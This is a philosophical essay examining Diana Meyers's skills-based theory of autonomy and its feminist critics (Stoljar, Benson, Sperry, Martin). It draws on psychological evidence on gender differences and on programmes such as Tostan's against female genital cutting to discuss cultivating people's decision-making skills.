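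Meyers based her picture of women on psychology published before 1989. Later studies confirm parts of it, but most of the average differences between men and women are small. Psychologists usually express such a difference as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. For comparison, *d* for height is 1.33.

Men report slightly higher self-esteem than women on average. *Gender differences in self-esteem* (1999) covers three national data sets with about 48,000 young Americans, and males scored higher in all three, with *d* between 0.04 and 0.24. *Multiple Dimensions of Self-Esteem and Their Relationship with Health in Adolescence* gives 0.21 as a widely cited overall figure and reports a wider gap of 0.33 at ages 15 to 18. Zuckerman, Li and Hall's *When men and women differ in self-esteem and when they don't*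 (2016) found a gap of only 0.11. Even with a gap of 0.21, according to Replication Index's *Why do men report higher levels of self-esteem than woman?* (2020), someone who guessed that every man has above-average self-esteem and every woman below-average would be right 54% of the time, against 50% for tossing a coin.

The gap also depends on what people are judging about themselves. *Gender Differences in Domain-Specific Self-Esteem* (Gentile, Grabe and colleagues, 2009) pooled 115 studies and found that men rated themselves higher on physical appearance (0.35) and athletic ability (0.41), while women rated themselves higher on moral and ethical conduct (0.38). The result for appearance fits Piper's complaint about media images. Confidence at work also varies by field. In *The Enduring Gender Gap in STEM*, a 2026 meta-analysis, men's advantage in confidence about their own abilities was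 0.05 in biology (statistically indistinguishable from zero), 0.24 in mathematics and 0.53 in physics. A general lack of confidence in women would not produce such uneven results. Differences in encouragement and practice might, but so could stereotypes about physics.

The evidence on assertiveness is somewhat stronger. Hsu, Badura and colleagues (2021), in *Gender, "Masculinity," and "Femininity"*, pooled 928 samples with about 255,000 participants. Men scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on agency, which includes assertiveness and independence. By the same calculation as for self-esteem, a guess from sex alone would be right about 58% of the time. Women scored 0.56 higher on communion, which includes warmth and concern for others. These scales are an awkward test of Meyers's view, because psychologists designed them to measure traits that people consider desirable in men and in women.

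*Situational self-assertion in self–other dilemmas among young adults in five cultures*, a 2026 study, comes closer to what Meyers meant. Participants faced conflicts between their own interests and someone else's. Men asserted themselves more than women in China, Korea, Taiwan and Japan, with gaps from 0.38 to 0.49, but there was no significant difference in the United States. In the Asian samples, the gap appeared only when the dilemma was important. This pattern fits Meyers's theory, since a woman who gives way on important matters loses more control over her life than one who gives way on minor ones, such as where to eat.

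Meyers's claim that women are more easily influenced has fared worst. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (2024) reports that most recent studies find no significant difference in conformity between men and women. The exceptions tend to show women and girls conforming more, as in a study of 125 children in Vanuatu. Small studies often miss small differences, so these results do not prove that men and women conform equally. But men also conform readily. In Solomon Asch's experiment, actors gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines, and the 123 real participants, all men, went along with them 36.8% of the time. In 44 close replications, most of them with male American students, the average was 25%, according to *The power of social influence*.

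Researchers have tested Meyers's claim about men's emotional skills less directly. *Gender and Accuracy in Decoding Affect Cues*, a 2025 meta-analysis, shows that women read other people's emotions slightly better than men do, with an effect size of 0.24. But a man who reads other people's emotions poorly may still know his own well.

It is harder to tell whether oppression explains these gaps. *Gender Differences in Agency and Communion across 137 Nations*, with 6.4 million participants, shows the largest gaps in agency in countries with high power distance, where people accept steep inequalities of power. This is roughly what Meyers would expect. But PsyPost's *Self-esteem gender gap more pronounced in western nations* (2016) reports a larger gap in self-esteem in Western industrialized countries, where women generally have more legal and economic freedom. Perhaps women who compete with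 men also compare themselves with men. If so, low self-esteem is a poor measure of how much an upbringing has held someone back.

These studies measure traits, mostly through self-description, rather than the skills Meyers lists. They also average over everyone, including the many women whose parents didn't raise them in the traditional way. So they leave open whether a strictly subordinate upbringing stunts these skills. But they undermine any general ranking of men above women today, and a person's sex is a very weak predictor of how well she can govern herself.

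### Narrow skills and narrow options

Suppose two women both say they could never have become engineers. The first grew up where the only college admitted no women. Her options were narrow, but she may have used every autonomy skill very well in making the best of them. The second had the marks and could have applied, but it never occurred to her. She lacked the imagination, in Meyers's sense, to see engineering as an option for her.

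*Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect* (Wilson, 2020) similarly distinguishes psychological autonomy, which is control over one's choices, from external autonomy, which concerns a person's dealings with the world outside her mind. A person who freely decides to stand up, then discovers that someone has tied her to the chair, has psychological autonomy but lacks external autonomy.

Meyers's theory of skills explains only the case of the woman who never thought of applying. The Stanford Encyclopedia classifies the theory as causal, meaning that social conditions can help or hinder the development of a person's abilities but are not part of what autonomy is. On constitutive theories such as Oshana's, social conditions are part of autonomy itself, so an enslaved person lacks autonomy no matter how capable she is.

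Meyers sometimes blurs the difference between skills and options. Her claim that men have more life plans to choose from could mean that society offers women fewer, or that women recognise fewer of those on offer. Her 1989 standard for full autonomy also depends partly on circumstances. Under it, a fully autonomous person may lack control over her life only because of unavoidable human limits or because the lack helps her to live as she has chosen. A closed college is not an unavoidable limit, so the woman it turned away would fall short of full autonomy even with perfect skills.

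People with few options can end up with weaker skills because they get little practice in making decisions. But a woman may also have the skills and find it unsafe to use them. *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?* compares average differences between men and women with the results of experiments that gave some participants more power than others. The two sets of results were strikingly similar, and men tended to resemble the people who received power. This similarity does not establish a common cause. But if giving people power in an experiment makes them behave more as men typically do, some of women's deference may come from their present position rather than from skills they never learned. A woman who defers because of her position needs a better position more than she needs lessons in assertiveness.

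Confusing skills with options can also insult people. According to an essay in The Philosopher, if we equate being oppressed with lacking autonomy, we are likely to conclude that poor women are bad judges of what should happen to them. Stoljar thinks that oppression often impairs autonomy, but she accepts that words like "deformed" put the blame in the wrong place. She says that Vasanti's decision to stay with her violent husband may not have been autonomous, but that her agency would still be relatively unaffected. If Vasanti stayed because she had nowhere else to live, she may have judged her situation accurately, and a place to live would help her more than questions about her feelings.

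Little of this work compares upbringings by class or race. Charles notes that Meyers's account of feminine upbringing seems to presume a privileged household, in which a full-time mother raises her daughter for the same role. Any child can lack role models, opportunities and encouragement to develop a skill, so the general mechanism is not limited to such households. But Meyers's four reasons concern a particular way of raising girls. A daughter who had to earn wages at fourteen, for example, may have had plenty of practice in standing up for herself but very little time to ask what she wanted.

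## Whether skill is enough for autonomy

Oppressive socialization sometimes damages a person's skills, but it can also leave them intact and teach the person a false norm to reason from. Meyers's theory explains what goes wrong when skills are missing, but many critics think it cannot explain what goes wrong when a woman reflects well and still concludes that she belongs in a subordinate position.

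### Skilled reflection from a false starting point

The standard example is Paul Benson's student, who does well at college but feels bad about herself because of her looks. Meyers can deal with the simplest version of this case. If the student never asks whether she wants to live this way, she is not governing herself, however determined she is to diet. Her regular unhappiness is also a sign of inner conflict that skilled introspection should notice.

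But suppose she does ask. She notices that she comes home from parties ashamed, and correctly works out that she envied the prettier women there. Her friends listen kindly and recommend a hairdresser. She remembers that people were nicer to her the year she lost weight. When she imagines giving up make-up, she pictures men looking past her. She reasons that an hour a day is reasonable if it makes her worth something. After missing a week at the gym, she forgives herself and goes back. She has used all seven skills on Meyers's list without questioning the belief that a woman's looks measure her worth, because she relied on that belief to interpret everything she found.

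The student brings the same belief to each of her skills, so they don't correct one another. In her case, a set of skills lacks the advantage it seemed to have over Frankfurt's single act of endorsement, which was that a person can use one skill to check another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a procedural theory may then have to count a false stereotype as her own, and many philosophers find this conclusion unacceptable.

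Meyers saw the difficulty in a 2000 paper on women who choose genital cutting, where she warned that a theory like hers should not overlook the possibility that a smoothly functioning self needs "rigorous scrutiny and drastic overhaul". The admission is awkward because she had argued in 1989 that autonomy competency works to secure an integrated personality, and the student may have just such a personality.

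An argument Meyers makes against Andrea Westlund also applies to the student. Westlund holds that autonomous people are prepared to answer for their commitments when someone raises a legitimate criticism, but she lets them do this privately, by thinking up objections and replying to them. In her chapter in Veltman and Piper's collection, Meyers objects that private dialogue will not free a person tightly bound to a value system, who will presumably think up weak objections and be satisfied with her own replies. The same must be true of someone who introspects and reasons alone. Meyers's list includes communication skills, but the student used hers, and her friends share the norm. She probably needs to meet someone who doesn't share it before she can question it.

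### The contraceptive risk-takers

Natalie Stoljar concludes that a theory of autonomy has to look at the norms themselves. She tests her "feminist intuition", that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous, on a case in which nothing else seems to undermine autonomy. The case comes from Kristin Luker's *Taking Chances* (1975), a study of women who had abortions after unwanted pregnancies. These women could get contraceptives and knew how to use them, but had not done so. Luker argued that they were not irrational, because they had weighed the costs and benefits of contraception and decided to take the risk.

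The norms that the women cited in interviews help explain this calculation. Some thought it improper for a woman to plan for sex or have an active sex life, which gave them a reason not to use contraception. Others thought that pregnancy made a woman worthier, or that it was reasonable for her to prove her fertility to a man to get him to marry her, so pregnancy had a possible benefit.

Stoljar agrees that the women bargained with themselves and argues that they pass every procedural test she considers, including tests of endorsement, coherence and self-knowledge. She thinks they nevertheless lack normative competence, which requires true beliefs about norms and the ability to reflect on them critically. On this account, a woman who thinks that motherhood increases her worth believes something false, and cannot see that it is false because she has absorbed the norm.

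Elizabeth Sperry replies in *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013) that Stoljar judges these women by generalisations instead of looking at how each of them decided. One woman may have thought that fertility would make her a real woman. Another may have known that the men she could marry thought so, at a time when women had strong economic and social reasons to marry. The second woman would have been bargaining under real constraints, and she need not have shared the men's values. One interviewee gave up contraception because being responsible for it kept her from enjoying sex, which Sperry reads as a protest against oppressive expectations. Other women seem to have liked risk.

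Sperry distinguishes six ways a choice can be related to a desire that oppression has deformed, and the person is autonomous in only some of them. To tell them apart, an observer has to know how the person made the decision and in what circumstances. Sperry thinks this favours a procedural or weakly substantive theory of autonomy.

Sperry's argument about what outsiders can infer from conduct is convincing. However, Lee (2022) notes in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* that Sperry accepts that some of Luker's women may have lacked autonomy because they really had absorbed the norms. These women are in the same position as Benson's student, and Meyers still has to account for them.

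### Two ways of building values into a theory

In her 2014 chapter, Meyers replies to Stoljar, and also to Benson, who had argued that her own theory is not free of values. She answers with her Double Axis Thesis. Values can enter a theory of autonomy as limits on what autonomous people may choose, or as part of the description of how they choose. Meyers thinks philosophers have confused these two roles, and she gives each its own axis.

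The Directivity Axis measures how far a theory limits choices. Value-neutral theories are at zero because they set no limits. Value-saturated theories, such as one on which no woman can autonomously obey an oppressive norm, are at the far end. Meyers calls the theories in between value-laden, and she constructs several from a passage in which Stoljar objects only to women being "overly influenced" by such norms. One might deny autonomy to a woman who conforms constantly, like the robot wives in the film *The Stepford Wives*, but not to one who conforms now and then. Another might rule out only the most harmful norms. A third might deny autonomy to a woman who conforms solely to fit the feminine mould, but grant it to one who does the same thing mainly for her own reasons.

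The Constitutivity Axis sorts theories by the values they use to explain what autonomous choice consists of, and it has no scale. Meyers calls a theory value-utilizing if it uses any values in this way, and she doubts that anyone could construct a theory that doesn't. Even rational choice theory, often treated as a model of neutrality, relies on the values of consistency and knowledge of the relevant facts.

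| Theory | Limits on what one may choose | Values in the process of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Rational choice theory | None | Consistency, knowledge of relevant facts |
| Meyers | None | Insight, creativity, self-esteem, resilience, tenacity and others |
| Westlund | None | Rational dialogue, accountability to others |
| Benson (2005) | None | Confidence in one's competence, a sense of one's worth |
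| Stoljar | No conformity to oppressive norms of femininity | True beliefs about norms, critical reflection |

Meyers can grant that her list of skills is full of values and still call her theory value-neutral, because an autonomous person shows resilience and insight in how she makes decisions but doesn't have to make them her goals. Meyers borrows a distinction from the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, who thinks people make their commitments and do not merely discover them as facts about their psychology. Someone who picked up resilience in childhood may never have committed herself to it.

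Meyers compares autonomy competency with the experimental method. Scientists using it have to value accurate data and replicable results, but these values do not determine which questions they ask or what they find. Similarly, two sisters might think about their lives with equal skill, yet one might enter a convent and the other become a union organiser.

A scientist with a false hypothesis may get a result that contradicts it. But if Benson's student tests her belief about looks by watching how people treat her, she will mostly confirm it, because people who hold the same norm do treat her better when she is thin. By observing carefully, she learns what her society values, but she mistakes this for information about her worth.

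Experimenters also tend to discard false claims over time, even though their method does not fix the results in advance. Meyers expects something like this of autonomy skills. She thinks that women who have the full set and use it often are generally, in the long run, less likely to submit to oppressive practices and more likely to join others in fighting them. This is her prediction about what skilled people will do, not a condition they must meet to be autonomous, and she does not claim that the skills protect them completely.

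The axes are not always independent. Stoljar includes true beliefs about norms in the process of choosing, so on her theory a person who chooses properly cannot abandon the correct norms. Benson accuses her of confusing autonomy with orthonomy, being ruled by what is right. Meyers agrees with him, and grants in a footnote that the axes are less distinct in such cases. So Meyers can't defend her own neutrality merely by saying that her values belong to the process, and must also show that they do not rule out any choices.

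In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen argues that the usual distinction between neutral and substantive theories is confused, and that, at least in liberal societies, the real question is whether reasonable people can accept the values a theory implies. Meyers's theory would probably do well by this standard, since few people object to insight or resilience in someone making a decision. Self-respect may be more contentious, depending on what she means by it.

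### Why Meyers thinks feminists should want neutrality

Meyers has practical reasons for preferring neutral theories. Feminists have long complained that other people silence women, and a theory that dismisses some women's beliefs about how to live before hearing them would do the same. Feminist values also change and remain open to dispute. A theorist who builds today's feminist values into the definition of autonomy may condemn a woman who has carefully chosen a traditional practice and praise another who repeats feminist opinions only because her colleagues hold them.

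She also draws on Serene Khader's work on adaptive preferences. Khader points out that two people can do the same thing when only one of them is acting on such a preference, and that nobody can see their reasons. When women lack goods that people from many cultures would agree are basic, Khader treats this as a reason to suspect adaptive preferences. But she thinks an outsider can confirm or dismiss the suspicion only by investigating it with the women themselves.

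Susan Babbitt thinks a person may need a conversion experience that she has not autonomously chosen before she can lose such preferences and become autonomous. Meyers objects that a person who has not chosen her conversion may end up following a deranged cult leader, and that Babbitt offers no way to tell good converters from bad ones. Meyers does not object when someone chooses hypnosis to stop smoking. Finally, a neutral theory does not make a woman's autonomy depend on how far she defies unjust norms.

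Except perhaps for the argument against Babbitt, these are mainly reasons for wanting a neutral theory, and someone could accept them and still believe that the student lacks autonomy. Laura Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, traces some of the disagreement to the different purposes for which philosophers use the word "autonomy". Those who connect autonomy with respect and freedom from interference want as many people as possible to qualify. Martin uses it as a standard for judging whether a society is just, and a theory that most people satisfy is a poor guide for that purpose because it can hide the damage that injustice does. She denies that a finding of diminished autonomy automatically justifies disrespecting or excluding someone. If Martin is right, Meyers's fear of silencing women is a reason to be careful about how we use such findings, but a weaker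 reason to avoid making them.

### Whether the skills need self-respect

In 1989 Meyers said that people need self-respect to achieve autonomy competency. She denied that self-respect was a masculine value, or a perfectionist one that holds everybody to an ideal of human excellence. In the 2014 list, the requirement remains mainly in the self-nurturing skills.

Benson responded in 2005 by calling her theory "weakly substantive", his label for theories, including his own, that have some normative content but put no direct limits on what people may prefer. He held that people act autonomously if they take ownership of their actions, which requires confidence that they can explain those actions to others and a sense that they are worthy to do so. On this view, a woman can follow an oppressive norm autonomously as long as subordination has not destroyed her belief that she is fit to answer for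 herself.

Meyers accepted the label "weakly substantive" in a 2008 book review but withdrew her acceptance in 2014. She thinks "weakly" misleads readers into placing such theories midway between neutral and value-saturated ones, although they don't limit choices at all. Benson told her by email that he had not intended to describe a midpoint and that he endorses the Double Axis Thesis. In his chapter of the same collection, he leaves open whether his view is weakly substantive or purely formal.

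This settles the dispute over the label, but whether self-respect rules out some ways of life still depends on which kind of self-respect Meyers means. In a 1995 essay that Lee discusses, Meyers distinguishes a moral conception from a psychological one. On the moral conception, a person has a duty to uphold her dignity, including by resisting attacks on her rights, and she cannot respect herself too much. On the psychological conception, she respects herself if she does what she considers worthy of herself, even if it is immoral.

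If the skills required moral self-respect, the Deferential Wife would lack autonomy because she values her husband's interests above her own, and Meyers's theory would then restrict which choices can be autonomous. If they require only psychological self-respect, the theory stays neutral about choices, but the wife easily meets the requirement because she is proud of serving him well.

Meyers's description of self-nurturing makes the test somewhat harder to pass without condemning anyone's values. The skills should enable a person to carry on when she finds that her life has taken a wrong direction. If the wife's pride depends entirely on her husband's approval, she may collapse when he leaves her or when she starts to doubt that he deserves her service. A nun who has vowed obedience might be able to lose her faith, grieve, and build another life. Such a nun has the skill and the wife lacks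 it, even though both defer. The theory can therefore require some self-regard without prohibiting deference, although people with a secure sense of their worth will probably find extreme deference less attractive.

### The macho male

Meyers's 1995 essay also contains a harder case for her, a man she calls the unregenerate macho male. His society expects him to overpower his wife, and sometimes to beat her to remind her of her place. He does this and respects himself for it, so by the psychological standard his self-respect is excellent.

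Meyers nevertheless thinks that he fails to respect himself properly, because he bases his self-respect on an immoral but socially approved role that he did not adopt autonomously, rather than on being a self-governing agent. He accepts sexist convention so completely that he cannot see his own cruelty.

She gives two grounds for this verdict, but only one is compatible with neutrality. If he lacked autonomy because the role is immoral, her theory would prohibit certain choices. She therefore has to rely on the claim that he never examined the role. But then she must accept that another man could examine it with real skill, understand what he does to his wife, and autonomously keep doing it. This result is unpleasant but defensible, since people can govern themselves and still behave wickedly. That man is also easier to blame, because he can't plead ignorance.

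Lee uses the macho male to criticize Stoljar, not Meyers. If people lose autonomy by absorbing false norms, the man who beats his wife lacks it as much as the woman who takes contraceptive risks and thinks pregnancy will make her worthier. Lee finds this implausible and argues that the two differ in social standing, which affects what they can do and what they risk by doing it. A woman who insists on contraception may get a reputation for sleeping around and lose her chance of marriage, whereas a man who stops beating his wife risks little more than looking soft. Lee concludes that the man has more autonomy than the woman and is more liable for how he uses it.

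The comparison also matters for Meyers, although Lee does not discuss this. If the husband and wife both took over their roles without examining them, her theory implies that they lack skill to much the same degree. Meyers could reply that she is measuring skills, and that the husband's advantage lies in his options. That seems right, but it means that skills are only part of what we want to know about a person's control over her life. The husband could easily change course if it occurred to him, but because the norm benefits him, he has less reason than his wife to question it.

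Lee considers blaming the man for what he does, whatever his degree of autonomy, and rejects this because it leaves out his social position. But we can take his position into account without calling it autonomy, for example by saying that he had an easy way to stop and that his wife bore the consequences when he didn't.

### When women pursue autonomy and lose it

Stoljar assumes that the women in her examples have accepted an oppressive norm. Martin describes women with what she calls thwarted autonomy, who value independence but pursue it in ways that reinforce their subordination. One is a Duke University student who appeared in violent pornography in which men degraded and choked her. She told interviewers that the work made her feel strong and independent and had given her back her agency, and that she could refuse whenever she wanted.

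Martin's other case comes from Susan Bordo's writing on anorexia. Bordo thinks self-starvation is more than a symptom of illness or an attempt to look like a model. In the accounts she studied, young women associated the mature female body with uncontrollable hunger and need, and self-control and freedom with the mind, which their culture treats as masculine. By starving, they tried to prove they had these masculine virtues. But they became frail and took up little space, as traditional femininity demands, and they gave food the attention they could have given their talents.

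Martin thinks both families of theory misdescribe these women. Substantive theorists say the women have absorbed oppressive norms and cannot see through them, but they are also rebelling against those norms and have chosen the right value. Procedural theorists, among whom Martin includes Meyers, usually have a causal view of social influence, so they look for things like coercion or being denied an education, and the Duke student suffered neither.

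Martin's own expressivist view comes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. On this view, people's desires and values are at first unclear even to them, and reflection alone does not make them clear. A person has to express them publicly, see what she has done and how others take it, and try again. Someone who cares about justice might start by posting about it online, find this shallow, and join a local group instead, and in doing so find out what she cared about. But the available forms of expression come from her society, and they affect what she takes herself to want. In a society that treats control as masculine and appetite as feminine, a girl who wants control over her life may express this by refusing to eat.

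The criticism of procedural theories is only partly fair to Meyers. For example, she thinks images of motherhood influence people without coercing them. In her account, the authentic self also emerges partly through action, as Martin thinks self-understanding does. Martin treats autonomy as an activity that people can do more or less well, which is close to calling it a competency.

Martin also explains why skilled people can go wrong together. Her example is the period when psychiatry treated homosexuality as a disorder. A patient might listen to his analyst, take the criticism seriously and try to revise his life accordingly. He would be communicating and reflecting well, but the better he did so, the further he would move from what he wants. At that time, neither he nor his analyst may have had any other way to understand his feelings. People usually have to develop new interpretations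 together, so the interpersonal skills that Meyers left off her 2014 list would help him more than additional introspection.

Martin has only outlined her theory so far, and she supports it with two cases that others could interpret differently. The Duke student might have been right about her own life. Martin treats what people say about their own lives as an important starting point, but not as conclusive. She therefore has to explain how an outsider could know better, which is the problem Sperry raised against Stoljar.

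### Which parts of the theory survive

The examples of the student and the patient show that the skills are not enough to free a person from a norm that everyone around her shares. Meyers does not claim that they are, and she thinks it is an open question whether any one theory can explain both autonomous choice and the loss of autonomy that comes from adaptive preferences. She shares Westlund's intuition that deeply deferential people are not autonomous, but her theory supports it only if their skills are deficient. If a deferential woman's skills are in good order, Meyers has to give up either the intuition or her neutrality.

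The claim that people need these skills is much stronger, because Meyers's critics rely on the skills too. Stoljar requires critical reflection, and Martin's account depends on people noticing that an action did not express what they meant and then revising it. Meyers can keep a limited form of neutrality and consistently refuse to prohibit any way of life, as long as she interprets self-respect psychologically and accepts that a skilled and reflective person may choose to be cruel or subservient.

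Sperry's and Khader's arguments support Meyers's view that nobody can tell from a woman's conduct alone whether she is autonomous. The student's hour in front of the mirror does not show whether she has examined her reasons, or what other views she could compare them with. She might learn more from a friend who has never thought of looks as a measure of worth than from reflecting further on her own. But she would still need imagination to picture herself living as her friend does, and introspection to find out whether she would like it.

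## Strengthening skills instead of obeying or overruling

A friend who doesn't measure people by their looks could help Benson's student without obeying or overruling her. The friend might ask how the student spent her evenings in the week she missed the gym, describe her own mornings, and leave the student to decide what to change. This is cultivating: helping a person exercise her autonomy skills and then accepting the answer she reaches. Meyers recommends something close to it for education programmes, but she did not propose it as a general policy for friends, doctors or AI assistants, so the argument for extending it to them is a reconstruction from her theory.

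A helper has to ask thoughtful questions, rather than defer to whatever the person says first, and then accept the person's own answer. She hasn't accepted it if she keeps asking until she hears the one she hoped for. She can say that she disagrees, as long as she doesn't get in the person's way merely because she thinks poorly of the person's reasons. But she doesn't have to stand by while someone harms other people. A friend of Meyers's macho male can help him think about his marriage and still call the police when he hits his wife.

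### Persuading, nudging, teaching and boosting

People can influence a decision in several other ways without forcing it. These differ mainly in what the influencer would count as failure, as the case of the wife who is about to resign shows.

| Policy | What a friend does | What the friend counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading | Argues that she should keep her job | She still resigns |
| Nudging | Puts a form for unpaid leave on top of the resignation form | She still fills in the resignation form |
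| Teaching a conclusion | Explains that wives who give up careers regret it | She doesn't come to believe it |
| Boosting | Shows her how to compare the household's income in each city | She can't make such a comparison next time |
| Cultivating | Asks what she would miss, and how she pictures an ordinary Tuesday after the move | She decides without having thought about her own life |

Persuasion can exercise a person's skills, since she has to reason about the arguments. But a persuader has already chosen the conclusion and will be tempted to leave out whatever counts against it. Supplying facts differs from teaching a conclusion. If the wife doesn't know that her employer allows transfers, she can't picture herself working at another branch, so telling her about transfers helps her imagination and leaves the decision open.

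The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" for a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding any option or greatly changing its cost. For example, an employer can enrol all new staff in a pension unless they opt out. More of them then save, including many who have never thought about retirement. A nudge may lead people to the choice they would have made on reflection, but it works even if they don't reflect.

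In a 2017 paper, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudging with what they call boosting, which improves people's competence to make their own choices instead of targeting a particular behaviour. One standard example is teaching people to interpret medical tests by turning percentages into counts. Suppose that 1% of the women at a screening have breast cancer, and that the test detects 90% of cancers but gives a false alarm to 9% of healthy women. Many people guess that a woman with a positive result almost certainly has cancer. Counts make the answer easier to see. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so only 9 of the 98 women with positive results have cancer, or about one in eleven. Someone who learns this method can use it on the next test. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff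 expect the effect of a boost to outlast the intervention, whereas people tend to go back to their old behaviour when a nudge ends. People can also refuse a boost, because it needs their cooperation.

Cultivating is a kind of boosting that strengthens autonomy competency, but it differs from other boosting in two ways. First, only the wife can ultimately tell whether moving suits her, whereas a teacher can check whether a student has calculated a risk correctly. Second, people can use other competences to meet someone else's standards. If the wife learns to compare incomes and uses this only to run her husband's household more efficiently, the boost has succeeded, but she hasn't exercised autonomy competency, because she hasn't asked what she wants.

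### The argument for cultivating

Meyers's theory supports an argument with four premises:

1. A reported wish carries authority to the degree that autonomy skills produced it.
2. Adults can improve these skills with practice.
3. Overriding a person gives her no practice and puts another's judgement in place of hers.
4. Deferring to a person leaves weak skills weak.

If all four premises are true, someone who wants a person's wishes to carry more authority should help that person strengthen her skills. But each premise needs some qualification.

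### What gives a wish its authority

"Authority" in the first premise is ambiguous. A wish can have authority because it is evidence of what a person really wants, or because she has the right to decide.

The premise is plausible as a claim about evidence. The Deferential Wife's statement that she would like to move gives us less evidence about her than the same statement from a woman who has pictured the alternatives. The premise matters less for simple wishes, because hardly anybody needs much introspection to know whether they prefer tea to coffee.

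People's right to make their own decisions does not depend on how much they have thought about them. A voter who copies his father has one vote, the same as a voter who has read every party's programme. A woman who has thought little about her job may still leave it, and her neighbours have no more right to stop her than if she had thought about it for a year.

In Veltman and Piper's collection, Meyers discusses how doctors and social workers can judge whether a patient or welfare client is autonomous. Nobody can measure all of a stranger's skills in an emergency, so she proposes borrowing a simpler test from Westlund. The doctor or social worker asks the person about her reasons and sees whether she can answer for her decision. Someone who only repeats another person's words, or who reasons in a tight circle and avoids every question, may not be in charge of her decision. Meyers accepts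 sensible answers as sufficient for treating a person as autonomous, though she doubts that they are necessary.

Her reason is that people with well-developed skills will be able to give such answers. This shows that skilled people will pass the test, but a quick talker without those skills may pass too. Still, a test that is too lenient is safer here than one that is too strict, because it protects skilled people from interference, even though it leaves some unskilled people to make their own mistakes. The interviewer also has to choose the setting carefully. Meyers describes a woman who is tongue-tied with her domineering husband but may be articulate and self-critical in a quiet moment alone.

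Given this distinction, the premise supports both parts of cultivating a person's skills. When her skills are weak, her stated wish is poor evidence of what she wants, so there is reason to help her find out. Her right to decide doesn't depend on skill above a low minimum, so there is also reason to accept what she then says.

### Whether adults can improve: programmes on genital cutting

Meyers thinks that some people need to work at autonomy as adults. In the 2014 chapter, she quotes Frankfurt's remark that the enjoyment of freedom comes easily to some while others must struggle for it. She says those who struggle may sometimes need to cultivate methodical ways of making decisions. Her main examples of adults getting help with this come from her 2000 paper on female genital cutting.

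Female genital cutting is the removal of part or all of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. *Successful Approaches to Ending Female Genital Cutting* (Young McChesney, 2015) cites an estimate that about 87 million women aged 15 and over in 27 African countries and Yemen have undergone it. Among the Kikuyu of Kenya, it is part of a ceremony that makes girls into women, while in northern Sudan many people consider it necessary for cleanliness, beauty and marriage. Meyers argues that women who accept the practice are not always less autonomous than women who resist it. Some who accept it, she writes, conclude that tradition, marriage or having children matters more than bodily integrity.

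She describes three programmes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. One exercised introspection by inviting women to explore their feelings about their sexuality and take them seriously. Another asked women to empathise with those who had developed infections and with the families of women and girls who had died. A third asked them to imagine the lives of women from other cultures who shared their religion.

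That last exercise also involves reasoning. According to Young McChesney, many people believe that their religion requires cutting, although Christian and Muslim scholars find no basis for it in the Bible or the Qur'an. A woman who pictures a devout Muslim family in a country where nobody cuts girls can ask whether her own reason is really religious.

Empathy is not on either of Meyers's later lists of skills, where the closest entries are communication and memory. Meyers presumably included it because a woman deciding about cutting needs to know what it has done to others. She calls the result autonomy within culture, because the women used their skills without having to become alienated from their communities.

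These examples show how an educator can engage a skill, but they are weaker evidence that the skill improved. A woman may think imaginatively because a facilitator prompts her, then stop when the facilitator leaves.

### The Tostan programme in Senegal

Tostan, an organisation in Senegal, runs a longer programme. It began in the late 1980s as basic education and literacy classes for rural women, which staff tried to base on the women's own traditions. Facilitators kept hearing similar questions in different villages, so they added sessions on democracy, human rights and health early in the first year. Participants discussed these subjects among themselves and decided what to do. In 1997 the women of one village, Malicounda Bambara, publicly announced that they would stop cutting their daughters.

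An imam from a neighbouring village pointed out that families married their children into other villages, so a village that stopped alone would leave its daughters without husbands. Villages that intermarried then began to make their declarations together. In Meyers's terms, the women needed interpersonal skills as well as private reflection, because no mother could safely act on her doubts by herself.

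Young McChesney counts Tostan among the programmes that have ended cutting in whole communities. She attributes their success to community leadership, a focus on shared norms, and women's greater power. The most useful evaluation came from the Population Council, a research organisation. *Strategies for encouraging the abandonment of female genital cutting in West Africa*, by Diop and Askew (2006) of the Council, describes experience in Senegal, Burkina Faso and Mali. Before and after the classes, the Council's researchers surveyed twenty villages in southern Senegal that took part in the programme and twenty similar villages that did not. By their mothers' account, the share of daughters aged ten or under who had been cut fell significantly in the Tostan villages, even among families of women who had not attended, but did not fall significantly in the comparison villages.

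The comparison group makes this stronger than a simple count of declarations, but the study has several weaknesses:

- Nobody assigned villages to the programme at random, so the Tostan villages may have been readier to change.
- Senegal had outlawed cutting in 1999, which gave mothers a reason to deny it, especially mothers whose village had just condemned the practice.
- Some of the younger girls may have undergone cutting after the survey ended.
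- Participants learned to read, studied health and rights, and took part in public declarations, so the researchers could not tell which of these mattered.

The most serious problem for the argument about skills is that the evaluation counted cut daughters and opinions about cutting, so it could not distinguish a mother who spared her daughter after thinking hard about it from one who simply followed the new majority. The effect also spread to women outside the classes, which could mean that participants started good conversations with their neighbours, or that the norm changed and people conformed again.

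The evidence for the second premise is therefore thin on the most important point, whether practice improves an adult's introspection or her resistance to pressure. People can clearly learn particular techniques, such as reading a medical statistic, but for introspection and resistance to pressure Meyers mostly relies on a comparison with other skills that people keep by using them. The premise is reasonable, although the Tostan case doesn't prove it.

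### What people learn from being overruled

Overriding a person, by definition, replaces her judgement with someone else's. It is less certain that this teaches her nothing, and the campaigns against genital cutting give some idea of what happens.

In the 1920s and 1930s, Scottish missionaries in Kenya barred girls from school if they had undergone cutting, and barred their parents from church. As Young McChesney recounts, the ceremony then became a symbol of the nationalist movement. Egypt strengthened its ban in 2000, so that health workers risked three years in prison even if the parents had consented. Six years later, researchers surveyed 3,730 girls at middle schools in Upper Egypt and found that about 86% of those aged 10 to 14 had undergone cutting since the ban. The survey had no comparison region, so we can't tell from it how many families the law deterred, but the law didn't deter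 most of them.

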